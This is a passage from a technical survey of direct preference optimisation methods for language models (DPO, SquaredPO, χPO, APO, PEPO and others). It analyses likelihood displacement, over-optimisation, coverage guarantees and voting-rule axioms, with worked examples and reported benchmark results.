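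**Lemma 2.** Suppose $f$ has a unique minimum at some $c$ with $0 < c \le 1$, and that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as every response in it. Then every optimum of the modified problem satisfies $\pi(y \mid x) \le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for both the winner and the loser. To prove it, suppose the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ were above $c$ for some response in the data. Moving the excess probability to the best response outside the data would not lower the expected reward, but it would lower the penalty, because $f$ is smallest at $c$ and the response outside the data carries no penalty. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

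For DPO, $f(t) = t \log t$ has its minimum at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$, so at such an optimum both responses have lost at least 63% of their probability. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, the minimum is at $t \approx 0.57$. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$ and has its minimum at $t = 1$.

The three-response example shows the effect. The reference is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and the true rewards are the logarithms of $\pi^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Suppose the data compare only B with C, so that the best response, A, is missing. At $\lambda = 1$ the modified problem has these solutions:

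| Loss | Generator $f(t)$ | Minimum | A | B (winner) | C (loser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| χPO | $t\log t + \tfrac12(t-1)^2$ | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| DPO, rewritten | $t\log t - (t-1)$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| χPO, rewritten | $t\log t + \tfrac12(t-1)^2 - (t-1)$ | 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

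The first three rows follow the predicted order. The last two show a weakness in the condition. Subtracting $t - 1$ from a generator changes its slope by a constant, which cancels in the $f$-DPO loss. It also leaves the full divergence unchanged, because the ratios average to 1 under the reference. So $t\log t$ and $t\log t - (t-1)$ define the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss, but only the second has its minimum at 1. With the second generator, DPO itself is displacement-resistant. χPO protects the winner's probability slightly more than SquaredPO does.

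The position of the minimum therefore depends on how one writes the penalty, so it cannot explain why training with one loss displaces winners less than training with another. Pipano and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary and leave open what would be sufficient. Even with a minimum at 1, by Lemma 2 the winner's probability cannot rise above its reference value in the modified problem, and in the SquaredPO row it falls by more than a third.

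### What SquaredPO does differently

SquaredPO replaces the logarithm in DPO with the slope of SquaredPO's generator, $\log(t)/t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference. This function is much steeper than the logarithm when a response loses probability: at $t = 0.1$ it is about −23, compared with −2.3 for the logarithm. As $t$ increases, the function reaches a maximum of about 0.37 at $t = e \approx 2.72$ and then declines towards zero. Once a winner is more than 2.72 times as probable as under the reference, raising its probability further lowers its implicit reward. This limit is tight for long responses, because it is a gain of only 1 in log-probability.

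Every loss in the quasi-convex family applies an increasing function to the probability ratio $t$. SquaredPO uses $\log(t)/t$, which increases only for some values of $t$, so it lies outside the family and Hu and colleagues' impossibility theorems do not formally cover it. It still fails both criteria. It fails preservation because $\log(t)/t$ has slope 1 at $t = 1$, the same as the logarithm, so the loss always falls when the policy moves slightly away from a good reference towards the more popular response.

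The earlier argument for two responses shows that it fails strong interpolation. The ratios of policy to reference probability average to 1 under the reference, so either both equal 1 or one is below 1 and the other above. Since $\log(t)/t$ is negative below 1 and positive above it, the difference in scores is zero only if the policy equals the reference. The best difference depends only on people's preferences and $\lambda$, so it cannot produce $\pi^*$ for every reference.

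SquaredPO also loses its unique minimum by leaving the family. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the first has a probability of 0.1% under the reference but is preferred by 57.4% of people. At $\lambda = 1$, three policies minimise the loss, giving the first response probabilities of about 0.2%, 0.6% and 20%. DPO has a single minimum on the same data. Training from the reference would probably stop at the nearest of the three, although the other two have the same loss.

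Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and rejected summaries. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. These are the win rates:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO shows clear over-optimisation, meaning that quality declines while the training objective keeps improving. SquaredPO does not show this, but it barely improves on the starting model, which would score 50% against itself. After one pass, the three methods were nearly equal on general benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates of 29.2% to 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.90 to 7.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

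Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses whose probability fell during the first pass kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For a smaller model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 36% under DPO and 2% under SquaredPO.

The cause is hard to identify because all the methods used $\lambda = 0.01$, a standard choice for DPO. At that value, DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 200 to predict a label with 88% confidence. SquaredPO reaches the same confidence if the preferred response keeps its reference probability and the rejected one falls to 2% of its own, a change of only 3.9 in log-probability. SquaredPO therefore keeps the model much closer to the reference at the same $\lambda$. A DPO run with a larger $\lambda$ might also have avoided the decline.

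The early saturation of the loss seems a likelier reason for the smaller movements than the one Pipano and colleagues give. They describe SquaredPO as DPO with a $\lambda$ that rises for any response that loses probability, which should help a preferred response recover when its probability falls. But $\lambda$ also rises for the rejected response, and by more if that response has lost more probability.

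### Terms that protect the winner

Other remedies keep the DPO loss and alter the balance between its two parts. On a single pair, each of them moves the parameters along $c_w g_w - c_l g_l$ for some positive weights, at least near the reference. The winner then gains probability if

$$\frac{c_w}{c_l}\,\|g_w\|^2 > g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The table gives this ratio of weights for each method. Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and $\rho_l$ is the loser's probability divided by its probability under the reference model.

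| Method | $c_w / c_l$ | Extra setting |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | none |
| DPO with a likelihood term | $1 + \alpha / [\lambda\sigma(-\lambda h_\theta)]$ | weight $\alpha$ |
| DPO-Positive | $1 + \kappa$ if the winner is below its reference probability, otherwise 1 | weight $\kappa$ |
| Bounded-DPO | $1 + (1-m)/(m\rho_l)$ | mixing share $m$ |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic form | above 1 once $r_w + r_l$ is negative | penalty weight |
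| APO-zero | $\sigma'(r_w)/\sigma'(r_l)$ | choice of variant |

The likelihood term adds $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the usual fine-tuning loss on the winner. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that with the common settings $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this term pushes on the winner at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also fades as the gap grows, while the likelihood term's does not. When they trained a small model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss drove the winners' probabilities towards 100% and took the model far from the reference. With a small $\alpha$, the term does too little. In the refusal experiment, it stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering the data did.

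DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this constant pull. It subtracts $\kappa \max(0, -r_w)$ inside the logistic function, so the extra weight applies only while the winner's probability is below its reference value. In the example with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, any $\kappa$ above 1 would make the winner's probability rise instead of fall. However, the loss still tends to zero as the loser's probability vanishes, whatever positive probability the winner has. In a toy test by Cho and colleagues, DPO-Positive kept the winners' probabilities from falling but barely raised one of them, and some responses outside the data gained probability.

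Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the loser's probability with a mixture, $m\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. The mixture cannot fall below its second term, so suppressing the loser can lower the loss only by a limited amount. If the loss on a pair never rises during training, the winner keeps at least a fraction $1-m$ of its reference probability, so at the recommended $m = 0.5$ it can still lose half. This guarantee does not extend to real datasets, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. For a single pair, the exact minimum gives the winner a probability of 1 at every $\lambda$, which is as degenerate as DPO's minimum.

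On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 after DPO, 72.5 after DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the likelihood term and 74.3 after Bounded-DPO. Each score comes from a single training run and 541 instructions, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *C-3DPO* that the loss gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Their method, since renamed C2-DPO, adds a second equation. In its logarithmic form, the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses must sum to zero, so one response's probability can rise only if the other's falls. In its identity form, the sum of the two probabilities must stay equal to its value under the reference model.

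For example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser, and the loss is lowest when the winner is 20 times as probable as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. The logarithmic constraint gives about 0.063 and 0.003, and the identity constraint gives about 0.029 and 0.001.

Asadi and colleagues prove that under either constraint the winner's probability must rise and the loser's must fall. In practice they add the squared violation to the loss with a weight of 0.0002, which does not guarantee this. With that weight on the logarithmic form, the two log-ratios must sum to about −100 before the penalty's gradient on each reaches 0.04, compared with DPO's initial 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty can therefore stop an extreme collapse but still allow a considerable fall. The logarithmic form won more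 comparisons against DPO than the identity form did. The identity form is also very restrictive, because if the winner and loser start out equally probable, the winner's probability can at most double.

### When winners should become less likely

All these remedies assume that winners should gain probability. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. If the winner in a pair deserves 8 out of 10 and the loser 6, a model whose own answers deserve 9 should lower the probability of both. Such pairs are common in public data, and about 80% of the winners in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

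Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore comes in two versions:

$$\ell_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, while APO-down lowers both, the loser's by more. Neither needs an extra hyperparameter, but to choose between them a developer has to judge whether the winners are better than what the model already produces. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several kinds of pairs and measured its accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The starting model scored 41.5%. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

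| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, mostly from weaker models | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The model's own answers | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| The model's answers and GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of them | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |

In the first and third rows, the version that the quality of the winners would suggest did much better than the other. The second row is less clear, because APO-zero had the best single checkpoint there. Both versions lowered average accuracy when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winners from scratch, while plain fine-tuning on those winners raised it slightly.

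The third row also qualifies the advice to avoid similar pairs. GPT-4 Turbo changed as little as it could, so each winner closely resembled its loser, but training on these pairs with APO-zero gave the largest improvement. Training on the same pairs with DPO made the model worse than it was at the start. This is consistent with close pairs causing displacement under DPO but being useful with a loss that controls whether the winner's probability rises or falls.

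A preferred response can lose probability even at the correct optimum. When the whole population compares every pair in the three-response example, DPO at $\lambda = 1$ lowers B's probability from 0.40 to 0.32. B loses probability because A is better still, even though people prefer B to C by 3 to 1. A rule that no preferred response may lose probability would forbid this improvement. Asadi and colleagues make a similar concession about their own method, reporting that the best models in their experiments usually gave more probability to some responses outside the data.

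Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general training, since DPO has improved many instruction-following models. In the TL;DR experiment, DPO had already lowered the probabilities of preferred responses considerably after one pass, yet its benchmark scores matched those of SquaredPO. The collapse in quality came later, and the experiment does not establish whether displacement caused it.

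But the DPO loss does not direct the lost probability to better responses, because it contains no information about responses outside the data. Jian and colleagues trained a small model on right and wrong answers to $11 \times 12$. The right answers gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, but the model's original most likely answer also gained probability, although it was not among the preferred ones.

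The preferred responses' log-probabilities alone are therefore not enough to tell a harmless fall from a dangerous one. Razin and colleagues could tell them apart in the safety experiment because they sampled new responses and classified each as a refusal or not. They leave to future work where the probability goes for open-ended prompts, which have no such classification.

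## Reliability on responses the data do not cover

Moving probability to responses outside the data can cause over-optimisation, where the policy gets worse while its training objective keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this carefully for RLHF. They used one fixed reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised a policy against the second. With reinforcement learning, the first model's score followed the curve $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The score therefore rises, peaks and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

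### The 2024 scaling study

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, each at seven values of $\lambda$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

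Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the curve used for RLHF fitted them well. Loosely regularised runs often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model did worst. IPO was less prone to the decline and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. It also stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\lambda$, which may explain part of its advantage.

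Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the training pairs predicted the win rate. Win rates at first rose as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only once those responses had lost more.

### Coverage and the single-policy criterion

Learning theorists measure how well the data represent a policy by a coverage coefficient. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, the coefficient for one prompt is

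$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It equals 1 for the reference and grows as a policy puts more probability on responses that the reference rarely gives. In the three-response example, where $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, it is about 1.2 for $\pi^*$, 2.5 for a policy that always answers A and 5 for one that always answers C.

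The coefficient matters because it limits how far errors in a reward model can mislead. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of $y$, and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $e(y)^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon.$$

A reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses is therefore also accurate, on average, for any policy with a small coefficient.

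In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) state that the amount of data a reliable method needs to do nearly as well as some good policy should depend only on that policy's coefficient. This is a single-policy guarantee. A method with only an all-policy guarantee needs enough data for the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained model can never be much worse than the reference, because the reference's coefficient is 1.

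For long texts, the guarantee is useful against comparison policies that sample from the reference and keep only the better responses. Keeping the better half gives a coefficient of 2, and keeping the best 1% gives a coefficient of 100. By contrast, a policy that always outputs one particular text has a coefficient of $10^{40}$ if the reference gives that text a probability of $10^{-40}$.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

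Suppose a prompt has a common response and a rare one, which the reference model generates with a probability of 0.1%. The common response is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the rare one wins 27% of comparisons between them. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference model, the rare response appears about twice. If it appears exactly twice, it has a 7% chance of winning both comparisons. With many such rare responses, some will win both.

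Suppose that, because of these two labels, the reward model rates the rare response higher by 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%. The penalty for this change is 0.64, less than the estimated reward gain of 0.96. Replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference, would raise the penalty for the same change to 46.

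KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference and still make some responses enormously more likely than the reference does. For example, a policy with a divergence of about 1 can give a 1% probability to a response that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the reference.

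### χPO

Huang and colleagues' method is χPO, whose penalty adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The slope of the combined generator is $u + \log u$, so the loss is DPO's with one line changed:

$$\ell_{\chi\text{PO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,\phi[\rho_\theta(y_w)] - \lambda\,\phi[\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \phi(u) = u + \log u.$$

The loss also clips the argument of $\sigma$ to a fixed range. The chi-squared term alone does not meet the conditions for $f$-DPO, but its sum with the logarithm does, for any positive weight on the logarithm.

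If true rewards span a range $R$, the optimum of the new objective multiplies a response's probability by at most about $1 + R/\lambda$. Under a KL penalty, the factor can reach about $e^{R/\lambda}$. At $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the example above, χPO raises the rare response's probability from 0.1% to only 0.9%.

A larger $\lambda$ would also restrain DPO, but DPO would then learn less from well-covered responses. Huang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with four responses and $n$ preference pairs. Half the time, the reference policy produces a safe response with reward ½. It produces two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and otherwise a poor response with reward 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the learner can tell them apart only from data. With probability of about 13%, the pairs contain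 neither rare response, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method could reliably find the response with reward 1 from such data, but a good method should nearly match the safe response, whose coefficient is 2.

The exact solutions below are for $n = 1{,}000$ when the learner has picked wrongly. "Bad" is the probability of the worthless rare response, and "shortfall" is the loss in expected true reward compared with always giving the safe response.

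| $\lambda$ | DPO, bad | DPO, shortfall | χPO, bad | χPO, shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.19 |

Tuning reduces DPO's shortfall to 0.03 here, but χPO's smallest shortfall is about a tenth of that. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every $\lambda$.

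### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let $J$ be the expected true reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO returns and $\pi$ any policy to compare it with. With a suitable $\lambda$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can express, and $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The proof shows that χPO's policy is optimal for the penalised objective under its own implicit reward. Errors in that reward can inflate the policy's apparent value by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$, while the penalty grows like $\lambda C(\hat\pi)$. The inflation therefore exceeds the penalty by at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\lambda)$, whatever $C(\hat\pi)$ is. A KL penalty grows too slowly to offset the error like this.

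The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the pairs come from the reference policy, and that the network can express the optimum of the penalised objective. The best $\lambda$ also depends on $C(\pi)$, which nobody knows in advance, and if $\lambda$ is chosen without it, the bound grows with $C(\pi)$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound very loose. For $R = 3$, it multiplies the amount of data required by about 160,000. The bound therefore shows how the need for data grows as coverage gets worse, but it can't be used to decide how many labels to buy.

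Adding a likelihood term to DPO, a remedy for displacement, also gives single-policy guarantees, but these require the set of expressible policies to be convex. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantees can fail otherwise, and a language model's policies do not form a convex set. They also prove that when preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no method can reliably find a policy that no rival beats from data that cover only that policy. The data must also show how it compares with its rivals.

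χPO meets none of the earlier criteria that DPO fails. Since $\phi$ is increasing, the method belongs to the quasi-convex family, so it cannot satisfy strong interpolation or preservation.

Huang and colleagues tested it by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\lambda$ | Passes | χPO | DPO |
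|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of one pass with $\lambda = 0.05$, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. With long training or small $\lambda$, χPO degrades much less than DPO, though it also declined after four passes at 0.05, as it did in Pipano and colleagues' comparison with SquaredPO. In both comparisons, a DPO run with a larger $\lambda$ would have been a fairer test of long training.

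### PEPO: caution without knowing the data distribution

Public datasets often violate the assumption that preference pairs come from the reference model. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models.

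PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a DPO-like loss. When a pair has few comparisons, a smaller reward gap minimises the loss. To generate text, PEPO corrects the models' probabilities to put them on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, where the third is high because a label in that model's part of the data favoured it by chance. A second model gives them 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Ignoring the correction, the lower probabilities for each response are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03, so almost all of the third response's chance gain is removed.

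PEPO uses rejection sampling because the rescaling can't be computed over all possible texts. It draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives that response, divided by the probability given by the model it was drawn from. In the example, PEPO accepts 72% of draws. Sampling takes longer when the models disagree more.

| | χPO | PEPO |
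|---|---|---|
| Source of the pairs | The reference policy | Any fixed distribution, known or not |
| Policies in the proof | Any class that contains the penalised optimum | A separate parameter for every response |
| Needs to know $C(\pi)$ for its best rate | Yes | No |
| Result of training | One model | Several models, combined when generating |

PEPO's guarantee also depends on the coverage of a single policy, now measured against the distribution that produced the data. But the bound on how much data it needs grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is already meaningless for responses of 100 tokens. At that length, the theorem would also require more than 8,000 models, while the experiments used two or three. Barla and colleagues say the main open question is whether a guarantee can cover both general policy classes and unknown data.

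Their experiments extend the 2024 scaling study to larger models. With UltraFeedback as training data, DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped sharply for every base model. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. At each method's best pass, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PEPO beat its starting version in 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus a likelihood term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

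The theorem does not cover the version of PEPO used in these runs, a faster one that combines the models token by token. PEPO also used several models at generation time, while the methods it was compared with used one each, so some of its advantage may come simply from combining models.

### How the choice of pairs changes the optimum

A related requirement is that the learned policy should not depend on which pairs annotators saw, provided they saw each one often enough. DPO meets this requirement when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can be any distribution. IPO does not meet it even under these conditions, because its reward depends on the distribution from which the compared responses come.

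In the three-response example at $\lambda = 0.1$, IPO multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by 4.7 if the pairs are sampled from the reference. If 80% of the sampled responses are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, IPO multiplies the odds by 3.3. DPO multiplies them by 1,024 in both cases.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this dependence in general. When preferences are strongly transitive, as they are under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO ranks responses in the right order however they are sampled. But sampling better responses more often can widen the gaps between them, which makes the policy less varied. The paper proves that this happens among the top responses when there are a few good ones, sufficiently far apart in quality, and a long tail of poor ones.

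Without strong transitivity, the order of the rewards can also depend on how responses are sampled. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. IPO gives B a higher reward than A if C makes up more than about 2% of the samples. DPO also ranks B first if the reference policy is uniform and the three pairs are equally common. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, but no single distribution does so in every case. For some transitive preferences, changing the sampling distribution can move the best response to any position except last.

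### When the model supplies the next round's pairs

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new pairs and sometimes also as the new reference. If the reference is updated each round, DPO's minimiser under the Bradley–Terry model gains another factor of $(\pi^*)^{1/\lambda}$ each time, so ten rounds at $\lambda = 1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\lambda = 0.1$. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the most preferred response, however large $\lambda$ is.

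Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for IPO under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. If the reference only partly follows the latest model, the policy keeps some variety, but less when $\lambda$ is small or when more of the pairs come from the model itself.

Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, and start from a uniform reference. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the latest model in the new reference and $s$ its share of the sampled responses. The policy then oscillates without settling if

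$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2 s^2}{3\lambda^2} > 1.$$

With 75% majorities, a fixed reference and all pairs from the model, this happens when $\lambda$ is below about 0.14. Taking half of the samples from a fixed source halves that threshold. They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

They illustrate both effects with calculations on preferences built from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. The calculations use four responses per prompt and do not involve training a language model. The cycles are partly a result of how the preferences were built, because each pair is compared on a randomly chosen quality such as helpfulness or coherence.

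Fresh sampling also changes IPO's solution. Calandriello and colleagues prove that when both responses always come from the current policy, the solution is the equilibrium defined in Nash learning from human feedback, with a KL penalty on each policy. For DPO, the RLHF solution remains a stationary point under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The case for fresh responses

Song and colleagues argue that training needs fresh responses even if no one labels them. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage, meaning no policy can give any response a much higher probability than the reference does. RLHF needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it measures that divergence on the policy's own samples.

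Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both 0.01 too low. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each of these responses then has about 10% less probability than it should, and the third receives the rest. The KL divergence from the reference model is now infinite, although the implicit reward is almost perfect on the data. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the practical danger is a very large divergence.

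RLHF's guarantee can also be weak, because it depends on the largest probability ratio within the allowed KL divergence, and that ratio can be exponentially large. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF does not meet the single-policy criterion either.

They also show that missing data are not always harmful. Suppose a model scores responses from two features, with values $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. Training the model on a preference for the second response over the third raises the weight of the first feature relative to the second. The score of the first response then rises the most, although the data include no comparison with it. If the first response is the best, the model has extrapolated correctly, and a strict penalty on uncovered responses would have limited this increase.

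Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. HyPO still did worse on the summaries than reinforcement learning with a reward model.

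Hu and colleagues reply that comparisons of online and offline training have mostly tested DPO or other losses in the quasi-convex family, so the results may not apply to EXPO. They add that the compositional EXPO loss can use prompts without labels, which answers one criticism of DPO. They also argue that many advocates of online training still use DPO-like losses on the fresh data. Offline training is also simpler and cheaper.

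The first point is fair as far as the proofs go, since Song and colleagues prove their negative results only for DPO and IPO and conjecture them for other losses. But the compositional loss regularises the policy with a likelihood term on reference samples, and the same term did not give DPO a single-policy guarantee. The compositional loss has a different preference term, so the DPO result does not automatically apply to it, but Hu and colleagues do not prove a coverage guarantee for EXPO, and their experiments compare it only with other offline methods.

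## Axioms for combining the preferences of many people

Preference labels come from people who disagree. Minimising a loss combines their judgments into one policy, so every preference loss is also a voting rule. In Holliday and colleagues' framework, a rule takes the reference policy's probabilities for a fixed set of responses, together with a list of the annotators' rankings of those responses, called a profile. It returns new probabilities. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, supplies conditions, called axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet.

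### DPO and IPO as voting rules

DPO first gives each response a Bradley–Terry strength $u(y)$, chosen so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} n(y, y')\, \frac{u(y)}{u(y) + u(y')} = \text{wins}(y).$$

Here $n(y, y')$ is the number of annotators who preferred one of the two responses to the other. DPO then multiplies each response's reference probability by $u(y)^{1/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, as in the closed-form minimiser given earlier.

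An older voting rule, the Borda count, gives a response one point for every response that a voter ranks below it, added up over voters. If all voters rank all responses and the reference is uniform, DPO puts the responses in the same order as their Borda scores $B(y)$. Researchers therefore often associate DPO with Borda voting. Holliday and colleagues compare it with a rule that uses the scores directly, proportional Borda:

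$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta B(y)},$$

where $\eta > 0$ sets the weight of each point. With complete rankings and uniformly sampled pairs, IPO's minimiser is this rule with $\eta = 1/(\lambda m n)$, for $m$ responses and $n$ voters.

### Monotonicity, involvement and commutativity

Write $F(R, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the policy that a rule returns for the profile $R$. Holliday and colleagues study these axioms:

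- Monotonicity: if some voters move $y$ up and change nothing else, turning $R$ into $R^+$, then $F(R^+, \pi_{\text{ref}})(y) \ge F(R, \pi_{\text{ref}})(y)$.
- Positive involvement: the same inequality holds if $R^+$ is $R$ plus one new voter who ranks $y$ above everything else.
- Negative involvement: if the new voter ranks $y$ below everything else, then $F(R^+, \pi_{\text{ref}})(y) \le F(R, \pi_{\text{ref}})(y)$.
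- Commutativity: training on one profile and then another gives the same policy in either order, so $F(R_2, F(R_1, \pi_{\text{ref}})) = F(R_1, F(R_2, \pi_{\text{ref}}))$.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Positive and negative involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda, fixed $\eta$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Only if $\lambda \ge 3/8$ | No | No |

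Proportional Borda satisfies positive involvement because a new voter who ranks $y$ first gives it $m-1$ points and every other response at most $m-2$, so the score of $y$ rises by more than that of any other response.

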